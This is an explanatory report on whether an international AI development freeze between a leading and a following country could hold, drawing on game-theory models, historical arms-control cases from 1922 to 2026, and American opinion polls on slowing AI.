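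The last date also comes earlier if the leader is slow to restart. It moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and to month 10.9 if it takes two. Compute that doubles every three months instead of every six also moves the date to month 10.9. Doubling the length of the race to top-expert AI from 18 to 36 months moves the date only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

An agreement can last longer if it makes the pause safer. Suppose the follower commits to doing as much safety research as the leader, and both sides verify it. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk during a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the payoff example raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. This small increase makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so the critical window shrinks to 5.44 months and the last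 date moves to month 25.5. The gain holds as long as checking the safety research adds less than 27% to the monitoring cost.

AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find it very hard to separate safety research from capability research, because most projects mix the two. It proposes requiring companies to publish the research instead, so that none gains a private advantage by mislabelling it. Between rivals, publication would also give the follower whatever the leader had learned about capability. Gan does not account for this possibility.

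Gan also suggests scheduling the restart earlier and tightening the detection standard over time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that it is still unclear which conditions should decide when limits on AI are relaxed. The response window is an awkward candidate, because an agreement that ended when the window got too short would end when both sides had the most unused compute. AI Futures Project calls this compute "dry tinder" that could fuel a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves. It still expects that international agreements could gain years and perhaps decades, far longer than any period in Gan's example.

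### A follower that is closer, or has less to lose

The follower in the main example does very little research of its own. At the same level of capability, its research runs at 0.13 times the speed of the leader's. Gan also looks at followers that are just as far behind but rely less on copying:

| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Its own research, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month the agreement can hold |
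|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 | Never |
| 0% (compute equal to the leader's) | 1.00 | 4.4 | Never |

If the follower had as much compute as the leader but still trailed by six months, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and an agreement could start only if monitoring cost less, though halving the cost would be enough.

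The top row may be too optimistic for China. In the model, research speed goes with the square root of compute, so a follower at 0.13 of the leader's speed has the equivalent of 1.7% of the leader's compute. The estimates given earlier put China well above that. The Institute for Progress's ratio of 16 to 1 would imply a speed of 0.25, near the row that ends at month 8. Epoch AI's ratio of about 7 to 1 would imply 0.37, between the rows that end at months 8 and 2.5. This rough conversion ignores talent, chip quality and the share of compute that goes to research, but it suggests that 18.9 months is near the hopeful end even if one accepts the rest of the example.

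If the follower copies nothing, a gap in compute and a gap in capability can substitute for each other. At the baseline monitoring cost, an agreement with a follower that has equal compute can start only if the follower is at least 11.6 months behind. A lag of 7.3 months is enough if the follower has half the leader's compute, and 4.9 months is enough if it has a quarter.

When two countries have equal capability, any secret advance puts one of them ahead at once, and no amount of monitoring can prevent that. How long an agreement can hold then depends on how large a secret lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is decisive, the agreement never starts. If it takes 12 months of progress, the agreement can hold until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

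A larger lead has helped the agreement so far by giving the leader more time to respond, but it can also hurt the agreement by raising the share of control the leader expects after a race. If that share is 0.55 instead of half, the last month in which the agreement can hold falls to 10.8, and if it is 0.60, to 2.9. With the remaining 0.40, the follower gets 2.14 from cooperating and 0.76 from racing, but a successful breakout is still worth 3.2 because it wins everything. The follower therefore gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to break out, so the critical window rises to 11.15 months. If the follower would instead get the larger share, leaving the leader with 0.45, the agreement can hold until month 25.7.

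In the earlier example of 10 units of compute against 3, the follower's share is 0.23, which is smaller than any that Gan tries. Putting that share into Gan's formulas gives a critical window of about 20 months, longer than the 12 the leader has. The agreement could not start until the monitoring cost fell from 27 to about 16. The leader would have no reason to cheat, since it would get about 3.5 from keeping the freeze and 3.2 from breaking it. Nearly all the inspection would therefore be of the weaker side, which would probably be reluctant to describe the agreement that way to its public.

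Gan does not connect these two effects of a lead, so the model does not show which is larger. The best conditions for an agreement are a wide gap in capability and fairly equal stakes. The leader could move towards these conditions by keeping its technical lead and promising the follower a better share of the benefits, if the follower believed the promise. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a similar bargain, in which the follower gives up one technology in exchange for other discoveries from the leader. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the bargain works only if the gap is in a middle range.

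### When the race is too dangerous to threaten

In the calculations on whether both sides would sign, agreement got easier as the believed risk of a race rose, but enforcement can get harder. Gan's payoffs assume risks of 40% and 10%, which are less extreme than the 80% for a race and 2.3% for a three-year pause in the scenario they accompany. When Gan puts the scenario's risks into the game, a leader that discovers a breakout would rather keep waiting than race too. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from breaking out.

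Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so after 6.1 months the threat to restart the race becomes believable. At the baseline monitoring cost, the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. Something other than the threat of a race would have to keep the agreement in place for the first six months.

When the risks are lower, a pause now saves so little that neither side will pay much for monitoring. If a full-speed run to top-expert AI carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, a race between two countries carries a 28% risk. Each side's threat to restart if the other cheats is then believable from the first day, but the agreement lasts until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. An agreement of this kind needs governments that fear a race enough to pay for inspections, but not so much that they would refuse to race if cheated.

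### How much weight the dates can bear

*Agreements Have a Clock* is a single-author preprint, and its payoffs are illustrative. The author used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, then checked the output. Under the paper's assumptions, mutual racing also remains a stable outcome throughout, so two countries could meet every condition for an agreement and still race.

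The leader's temptation to break the freeze gets less attention than the follower's. In the main example, the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader breaks out, however much compute the leader has built up. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress is enough to give the leader a decisive advantage, the last date at which the freeze holds falls from month 18.9 to month 12.4. If the leader would need to reach top-expert AI, the date stays at month 18.9.

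Being overtaken during the freeze may not be a defeat. Gan runs a case where the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting. The follower passes the frozen leader, then slows down because it has nobody left to copy, and the leader still reaches top-expert AI first, at month 39.6. If reaching that level first is what matters, the follower's breakout fails and the clock in the main example measures the wrong thing. The clock matters if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because one side could use it for a cyberattack or coercion before the other catches up.

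Gan also assumes that every finding is true and that both sides accept it. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a model of competing firms, suggests what might happen otherwise. When the danger is high compared with the profits, its firms would stop if and only if their rivals did. If they can't reliably observe whether a rival has stopped, they enter a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the other will quit. However, Gan's game covers only one review date, and countries that expected to renew the agreement many times would have more to lose by cheating.

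### Freezing compute as well

The agreement has a time limit because compute grows during the freeze. Gan's proof that the response window shrinks towards zero requires the follower's research capacity to keep rising, and a freeze on both capability and compute would remove the main reason for it to rise. Gan doesn't report this case, but with no growth, the published equation and starting values give the follower a constant catch-up time of about 15 months. If the payoffs also stay the same, the agreement never reaches a closing date.

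Even an imperfect freeze on compute would help. If compute doubled every year instead of every six months, the follower's window would stay above the critical length until after month 40, when the planned pause would already be over. Hidden chips would do limited damage. A follower that secretly doubled its compute would still need about 12.6 months to catch up, because research speed grows only with the square root of compute and much of the catching up is copying.

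Better methods are harder to freeze than chips, and they have the same effect in the equation, since both make a secret programme faster. AI Futures Project expects researchers to keep finding ways to run models more efficiently even if companies had to use all their compute to serve customers. Safety research may also produce findings that speed up capability research. So with compute frozen, a secret programme would probably still get faster over time, but much more slowly.

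Freezing compute also costs more than freezing capability, because companies could no longer expand their services. If a compute freeze raised the cost of pausing from Gan's 0.2 to more than about 0.44, the agreement would fail on the first day, because the gain from cooperating would be less than the cost of the monitoring needed to deter the leader. Whether the extra cost is that large depends on the economics of the AI business, which the model doesn't cover.

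The level of the freeze also matters, because a higher level leaves less time to stop a breakout. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that each new model speeds up work on its successor, so the last stretch to dangerous capabilities goes faster than the one before it. Gan assumes the same effect. At full speed, the leader needs about 15 months for the first half of the capability scale and about three for the second. A government that waits for clearer evidence of danger before agreeing to a freeze therefore gets less warning of a breakout.

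### Knowing where the rival stands

Under a freeze with inspections, each side also learns how far ahead or behind it is. Gan treats this as common knowledge from the start. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that when there is no agreement, such knowledge can make a race better or worse.

In the model, two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each starts with a given research capability and chooses how much effort to put into safety, which slows its progress. The winner tries to use the technology, and the less it has invested in safety, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that harms both states. The results depend on how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small advantage in performance leads to victory.

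Learning a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that discover they are far apart compete less, since cutting corners would rarely change the result, while states that discover they are close cut corners drastically. In a perfectly decisive race between bitter rivals, the leader's safety effort is proportional to its lead, so a leader with half the lead it needs to feel secure takes half the possible precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge is safer than secrecy in most races and more dangerous in highly decisive ones. A race is safest, or at least no more dangerous than under secrecy, when states do not know even their own capability. Roussel and colleagues similarly say that uncertainty makes a pause more attractive, because neither side can be sure that a sprint would succeed.

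Cold War cases illustrate the argument. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, apparently hoping that the United States would give up the race. The Soviet Union never backed up the claim, American planners could not check it, and their fear of being behind set off a rapid build-up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik, launched the same year as the boast, was a public demonstration between close rivals, and it set off an immediate race, as the model predicts for that situation. However, one or two cases for each situation can't test the model, and the people who proposed the model also chose the cases.

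The missile case suggests that disclosure would help a freeze hold, because a follower that exaggerates its progress, or a leader that imagines a secret programme, can bring down an agreement that both sides are keeping. The Sputnik case suggests that disclosure could be dangerous if the agreement later fails. Emery-Xu and colleagues suspect that races become more decisive in their final stages, and Gan places the freeze at about that point. If two countries spent a year counting each other's chips and testing each other's models, found that they were nearly level and then abandoned the agreement, they would resume the race in the conditions where public knowledge is most dangerous in the model. If they found a wide gap instead, the same openness would make the resumed race safer.

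*Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before learning to control its risks. In the model, a laggard that is moderately hostile or not very capable holds back unless it catches up with the leader, which is mildly encouraging for a freeze that keeps the gap open. But a laggard that sees defeat as almost as bad as disaster has little reason to be careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more hostility means less safety in every version of their model, whatever the two sides know about each other.

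## Past arms limits between unequal powers

Governments have had to choose between an unequal limit and an open arms race before, first over battleships and then over nuclear weapons. Their choices partly test the models, whose payoffs nobody has measured. Of the five cases below, two are talks that produced a signed limit and three are proposals that were refused.

### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

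After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned large new battle fleets. Under Article III of the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922, in The World and Japan Database), they and two smaller naval powers agreed to abandon those programmes and build no more capital ships, the largest warships of the time, except as replacements. Article IV capped replacement tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The ratio for the first three was 5:5:3. The powers also scrapped many ships, so the treaty combined a reduction and a halt in building with a ratio limit.

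Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%. Its planners expected to fight an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific, and they thought an attacker needed about 1.5 times the defender's strength. At 70%, the Americans would have 1.43 times Japan's tonnage, and at 60%, 1.67 times. The difference between the two ratios was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty permitted.

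Two admirals on the Japanese delegation drew opposite conclusions from American wealth. Katō Kanji, the president of the Naval Staff College, held out for 70%. He believed war was inevitable and the United States could build ships without limit, so Japan had to prepare as fully as it could. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of the delegation, saw that a limit would also make the Americans shrink their fleet. *Washington Naval Treaty*, an unsigned encyclopedia article and a weak source, says Japan started the talks with 55% of America's capital ships and 18% of its GDP. If that is right, a 60% share was a little more than Japan had and far more than it could have kept in an open race.

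In the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, Japan's delegate Katō Tomosaburō accepted 60% of the American capital-ship tonnage in return for a limit on bases. Article XIX (text held by the National Library of New Zealand) froze fortifications and naval bases in parts of the Pacific. The United States could not strengthen Guam or the Philippines, Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong, and Japan could not strengthen its outlying islands. The article did not cover Hawaii or Singapore. Without strong bases in the western Pacific, the larger American fleet would have had trouble fighting there.

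Japan also kept its new battleship *Mutsu*. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a hobbyist's blog, Japan scrapped more of its older ships in exchange, while the Americans finished two nearly complete battleships and the British got permission to build two new ones. The Americans had an advantage in the bargaining because their codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions and knew Japan would settle for 60%.

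The limits lasted until the end of 1936. In 1930 the five powers met again in London and gave up their right to start replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, according to the treaty text on NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. The treaty also limited the smaller warships of the three largest navies. Japan was allowed about 70% of the American total in these, but only 60% in heavy cruisers. Many Japanese naval officers were furious, and in November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who later died of the wound.

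By 1934 Japan wanted equality. The United States and Britain refused, and on 29 December Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. It gained little by leaving. Katō Tomosaburō had expected the United States to outbuild Japan without the ratio, and in July 1940, after France's defeat, the US Congress authorised 1.325 million tons of new warships in a single act, more than four times Japan's old allowance for capital ships.

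### The Baruch Plan, 1946

The gap was much wider in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for atomic energy to a United Nations commission. The United States had about nine atomic bombs and no other country had any. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all atomic work that could lead to a weapon, and would inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the authority was working. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator.

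Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Every country would first agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and then deal with controls.

Each side proposed a sequence of steps in which the other would give up its main asset first. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have lost its bombs before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to foreigners and stopped its own bomb project while the Americans still had a stockpile. In return, it would have received a share in peaceful atomic energy and a promise of American disarmament. This is Powell's commitment problem, with the stronger party making the promise. Even if the promise had been honest, American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb, while Soviet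 scientists would have had to work it out.

The Soviet Union also expected to catch up. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, helped by spies inside the American one, and the first Soviet test came in August 1949. The UN commission approved Baruch's approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet participation. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any version of it, so the Soviet objection to the order of steps may have been partly an excuse.

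The Baruch Plan was harsher than a freeze in place because it would have permanently barred the follower from having nuclear weapons, though the leader was supposed to give up its own too. According to Rendall and colleagues, some writers now propose a similar international monopoly on advanced AI research, which would probably face some of the same obstacles.

### SALT I, 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) came much closer to a freeze in place. The United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in May 1972. One limited missile defences, and the other, the Interim Agreement, limited launchers for long-range missiles (land-based silos and submarine tubes). The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) reproduces the text with an official commentary. The first two rows below show the forces each side had in service or under construction. The third shows the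 ceiling each could reach at sea by retiring older launchers.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers | 656 | 740 |
| Ceiling for submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |

The first two rows add up to 1,710 American launchers and 2,358 Soviet ones. The Soviet Union had 38% more, so the United States was the follower in launchers.

The Interim Agreement set a higher missile ceiling for the Soviet Union than for the United States, but American strengths elsewhere made up for this. Many American missiles carried MIRVs, separate warheads that one missile can send to different targets. American missiles were also more accurate, and the United States had more long-range bombers, as well as bases near Soviet territory. The agreement limited none of these. *SALT II*, the Pentagon's official history from the OSD Historical Office, says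 the higher Soviet ceiling was meant to keep the two arsenals roughly equivalent.

The launcher gap had been growing before the freeze. *SALT 1*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, says that the Soviet Union was deploying some 200 land-based missiles a year, while the United States had added none since 1967. At that pace, the Soviet lead would have grown by another 1,000 during the five years of the agreement. According to testimony reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), supporters likewise argued in 1972 that the agreement, whatever its defects, left a better balance than no agreement would and was a first step towards better ones.

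Launchers were also easy to check. Each side relied on its own satellites and other "national technical means", and promised not to interfere with the other's or hide things from them. But the two sides could learn little about what was in the launchers by counting them. The negotiators agreed that neither side would enlarge its silos by more than 10 to 15%, and later argued about what that meant. A silo's volume rises by 15% if only its depth grows by 15%, but by 52% if its diameter grows by 15% too. They also couldn't agree on a definition of a "heavy" missile, so the Americans announced their own.

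Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator who favoured high defence spending, objected to the unequal numbers. Congress approved the agreement in *Public Law 92-448* (1972), which included Jackson's amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that did not give the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union. The Nixon administration backed Jackson. A Baltimore Sun editorial in the Congressional Record (1972) called it odd that the administration was trying so hard to placate hardline critics of its own agreement.

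### Equal ceilings at Vladivostok

The offset that had made the numbers acceptable soon began to look temporary. The Interim Agreement allowed both sides to modernise, and Soviet missiles could carry far more payload, or throw weight, than American ones. Once the Soviets had MIRVs and better guidance, they could use that payload to carry many accurate warheads. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary from 1973 to 1975, feared that a few hundred such missiles could destroy most of America's land-based force in a surprise attack.

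Other American officials were less worried. According to the OSD Historical Office, National Security Council staff found in 1972 that others in the government had exaggerated the threat. The Joint Chiefs of Staff considered a successful Soviet first strike on the silos nearly impossible. Officials with the same intelligence reports thus disagreed about whether their country was behind.

Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, first tried to keep trading one advantage for another. In August 1974 he asked Schlesinger whether the Soviets could have more launchers if the United States had more missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs). Schlesinger dismissed the idea because the warheads on American submarines were too small and inaccurate to destroy a silo. In Vladivostok that November, Kissinger explained that the two sides had struggled to work out how many extra warheads were worth how many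 extra launchers (The White House, *Press Conference of Henry A. Kissinger*, 1974).

The two governments had considered extending the Interim Agreement by two or three years, but new weapons on both sides would have been entering production just as the extension ran out. Each side would have spent the extension preparing for its end. A ten-year agreement avoided some of this but made unequal numbers harder to defend. Kissinger said that what had been acceptable for five years was not acceptable for 15.

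President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed on equal ceilings until 1985. Each side could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, up to 1,320 of which could be missile launchers with MIRVs. The Soviet Union dropped its demand for compensation for American bases near its territory. In their joint statement (The White House, 1974), both sides also promised to start talks by 1981 on what would follow the limits.

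Equal ceilings were easier to accept because each side had room to grow where it was behind. In 1972, American officials had put the totals at about 2,200 for the United States and 2,500 for the Soviet Union, so the Americans could add to their total while the Soviets had to cut theirs slightly. The Soviets were behind in MIRVs and, according to Kissinger, had not yet begun to fit them, so they could build up to the new ceiling. The Americans were already well on the way to that ceiling but did not have to remove any MIRVs.

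According to the Pentagon history, critics argued that setting ceilings above current levels without limiting modernisation made the arms race worse by pushing it towards more accurate missiles with more warheads.

Disputes over the details then delayed a treaty for years. The Americans were developing long-range cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that the Vladivostok terms did not clearly cover. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, complained that the United States might put 11,000 uncounted warheads on bombers. The Americans wanted the new Soviet Backfire bomber included, but the Soviets insisted that it was not meant for attacks on the United States. Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed SALT II in 1979. The Senate never voted on it, though both countries largely kept to its limits until 1986.

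### The nuclear freeze campaign, 1982–83

Jackson's demand for equality returned in the debate over a much broader freeze. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, called on both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and aircraft designed mainly to carry them. Her proposal would have closed the gap in SALT by stopping modernisation as well as growth in numbers. By 1982 the idea had a mass following. About a million people marched in New York that June, and in November voters approved freeze proposals in eight of the nine states where they were on the ballot.

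The two arsenals were roughly equal overall, but the Soviet Union led in warheads on land-based missiles, while the United States led in warheads on submarines and bombers. The balance in Europe was more lopsided. The Soviets had already deployed about 300 SS-20 missiles with three warheads each, although some were aimed at Asia. NATO planned to respond with 572 American missiles, but the first were not due until late 1983. A freeze in 1982 would have left the SS-20s in place and blocked the American missiles.

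President Ronald Reagan said in March 1982 that the Soviet Union had "a definite margin of superiority", which a freeze would preserve. A year later he added that a freeze would reward the Soviet build-up, leave ageing American forces more vulnerable and take away Moscow's reason to negotiate cuts. He also thought that negotiating what to freeze and how to verify it would take a long time and distract from the talks on reductions. Reagan preferred a resolution from Jackson and the Republican senator John Warner, which called for a freeze at equal and much lower levels.

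Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield, who led the campaign in Congress, answered that the overall balance was even and that a freeze would also stop the next generation of Soviet missiles. The second point is strong, because the administration's main worry was that Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy American silos. In April 1983 Reagan's commission on strategic forces, under Brent Scowcroft, further weakened the case against a freeze by finding the danger to the silos less urgent than many had claimed, since submarines and bombers would survive an attack. The commission still recommended a new land-based missile, and its finding did not affect the objection about Europe.

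The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution in August 1982 by 204 votes to 202 and passed a heavily amended one in May 1983 by 278 to 149. The Senate blocked it that October. None of these resolutions could have forced the president to agree to a freeze.

NATO began deploying its missiles in November 1983, and the Soviets walked out of the talks. Four years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles of this class, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. Reagan's defenders say that refusing the freeze made the agreement possible. Others give most of the credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, and the order of events doesn't show which explanation is right.

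### China and three-way nuclear limits

China has refused to join nuclear limits with the United States and Russia. The first Trump administration pressed for a three-way agreement in 2019 and 2020. China then had about 300 nuclear warheads by outside estimates, while the United States and Russia each had around 4,000 in their military stockpiles. Fu Cong, who headed arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, replied in July 2020 that China would be happy to take part if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level.

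Estimates of China's arsenal had doubled to about 600 warheads by 2025, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030, but China's position on arms talks has hardly changed. In August 2025 a foreign ministry spokesman called three-way disarmament talks with the United States and Russia "neither reasonable nor realistic". New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026. The ministry then repeated that China's forces were not on the same scale as those of the other two countries and that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage. China wants the United States and Russia to reduce their arsenals first.

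China probably has reasons besides warhead numbers for staying out of nuclear arms limits. A freeze in place would lock in its disadvantage, but an equal ceiling at the New START level of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads for each side would hardly have restricted China for years. China has shown no interest in either.

Inspections may be another obstacle. A small arsenal survives an attack partly because the attacker doesn't know where everything is, so China would risk more by opening its sites than the United States or Russia would. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is most severe for a state in that position. The proposals also offered China little in return. They did not limit American missile defences or precise non-nuclear missiles, which Chinese officials see as threats to their ability to retaliate. China has asked for a different kind of restraint, proposing a treaty in 2024 in which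 the nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other.

### How well a pattern fits

Followers may accept unequal limits if something offsets them or if the limits are short, and may come to resent them as they grow stronger. Both signed agreements had an offset. Japan accepted its limit in exchange for weak American bases in the western Pacific, and the United States kept its lead in warheads and bombers. Only the Interim Agreement was short, so a long limit is possible if the offset is good enough. An AI pause of a year or two might well be a short limit without an offset, but none of the five cases was one.

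An unequal limit may become a grievance when one side expects to lose whatever compensated it for the inequality, whether or not it is growing stronger. Japan's navy was divided over the Washington Naval Treaty ratio from the start. By 1934 Japan had a stronger position in Asia, but opponents of the ratio had also won control of naval policy. In SALT, the United States complained about the launcher numbers even though its own count had been flat for years, because it feared that Soviet modernisation was eroding the advantages that made up for its lower count. The Soviets had a similar worry about American cruise missiles that fell outside the Vladivostok ceilings.

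The Baruch Plan fits this pattern fairly well. It had no end date, the Soviet Union was catching up, and the main compensation was an American promise that the Soviets didn't trust. China's refusal to join nuclear arms talks fits the part about compensation, but the growth of its arsenal explains little, since China refused with 300 warheads and again with 600.

The freeze campaign is the most awkward case. In both 1972 and 1982, the Soviets led in land-based missiles and the Americans led in submarine warheads and bombers. Nixon signed a freeze on those terms, and Reagan rejected one. The American lead had shrunk in between, and the missiles in Europe were new, but the two presidents also judged the same kinds of weapon very differently. Leads in different weapons therefore make a freeze easier to agree on only if the government in power counts them as offsetting each other.

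A different set of cases could show a different pattern. In 1935 Germany accepted a limit of 35% of British naval tonnage with no special compensation, probably because its navy was so small that the limit left years of room to build. Germany renounced the agreement in 1939. The five cases here are all famous, and the two that led to signed agreements come from the few rivalries that produced any arms limit. Each case also involves several causes, so there is no way to know whether a 70% ratio would have kept Japan from leaving in the 1930s.

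### What is different about AI

These governments were freezing things that grew slowly. At 200 launchers a year, the Soviet land-based force would have grown by 62% during the five years of the Interim Agreement. If AI compute keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, it will grow that much in about six months, so a five-year term that seemed short in 1972 would be very long for AI. The SALT I talks lasted two and a half years. Compute would grow about elevenfold in that time, and the balance under negotiation would be very different by the end of the talks.

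Under past arms treaties, governments owned the battleships and missiles they agreed to limit, and could cancel their own orders. Private companies own most of the leading AI models and much of the compute, and sell what they produce with them. A concession that satisfies a government, such as a promise about military bases, does not help a company that has borrowed money to build data centres. Its owners would want separate compensation, or would lobby against the agreement.

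Disarmament is harder to check with software than with battleships, because a company that deletes a model may still have a copy. Copying also threatens the leader's advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any lead in AI short-lived. Soviet spies sped up their country's bomb program in the 1940s, but the country still had to produce its own plutonium before it could test a bomb. A follower that stole a finished model would need only enough chips to run it.

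AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, as the same paper points out. A frozen stock of chips can become more useful each year as algorithms improve, much as a frozen number of launchers could carry more warheads. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually allow people to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A follower that accepted fewer chips because it had better algorithms would be relying on an advantage that its rival could learn to match, as the United States was after 1972.

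## Surveys on slowing AI when a rival may gain

An unequal limit needs political support at home as well as agreement abroad. Senator Jackson's complaint about SALT was easy to follow because anyone could compare the two launcher totals, and opponents of an AI freeze could make a similar comparison. Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that AI should slow down, but many of the poll questions don't mention China, and hardly any specify whether China would have to slow down too or which country is ahead now.

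### Polls that leave out the rival

In 2023, 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. YouGov polled 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that argues for caution. In the 2025 Axios Harris 100 Poll, 77% thought companies should get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23% preferred speed even if it led to mistakes. Millennials were the least cautious generation, but 63% of them still chose slower progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025).

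In September 2026 Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 adults whether slowing AI development would be good or bad. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% said good, 13% said bad, and the rest were unsure or did not answer. Support has probably fallen less than the drop from 72% in 2023 to 55% suggests, because the pollsters worded their questions differently and almost a third of the Reuters/Ipsos sample took neither side. Among people who took a side, 90% wanted a slowdown in 2023 and 81% in 2026. The news may also have affected the later answers, because major AI companies had just called for a slowdown and 69% of respondents had followed the story.

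In another survey, published in October by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans chose "too fast".

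People who think AI is moving too fast do not necessarily want it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in which very few wanted to stop AI completely.

Opposition to superintelligence is stronger. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which supports a ban, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was safe and controllable, or should ever develop it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligence. The highest figure comes from the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, where 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. However, the pollsters asked people only to agree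 or disagree, and some respondents tend to agree with any statement.

Respondents would also lose little today from a ban on superintelligence, because companies could still improve the products people already use. A freeze at the present level would prevent those improvements.

### The option closest to a freeze

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also covers this harsher option. Respondents compared three policies in pairs. The first was mandatory safety standards, with guardrails to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and AI from evading human control. The second was a temporary ban on any system more powerful than today's until research proves such systems safe. This ban is close to a freeze with a single capability ceiling. Under the third, users would bear all the responsibility for illegal activity, and the government would not regulate developers.

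| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Safety standards or temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

Support for the ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% when the alternative was safety standards. Support for a ban on local data centres also depended on the alternative. It was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative included guardrails. So a politician who opposed a freeze could probably win the argument by offering safety standards, without having to defend unregulated AI.

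The sample came from opt-in web panels, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Given the sponsor's sympathies, any bias was probably towards caution, which makes the weak support for the ban more believable. But the ban in the question applied to AI developers in general, and the pollsters did not describe an agreement with China. Voters who rejected it might have done so because they expected China to keep developing AI.

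### Caution against staying ahead

Other pollsters have asked Americans to weigh caution against international competition. The AI Policy Institute did so in June 2024, in a survey first reported by TIME, and Fox News did so 18 months later, in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a survey by his polling firm, Change Research. Reuters and Ipsos asked a similar question in September 2026.

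| Poll | Sample | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | 1,040 Americans | A careful, controlled approach, or going as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans for the careful approach |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 for careful development, 2 in 10 for rapid |
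| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 voters | Stricter rules that might cede the lead to China, or less strict ones | A majority for stricter rules |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Safe and responsible development, or staying ahead of the rest of the world | 73% for safety, 23% for staying ahead |

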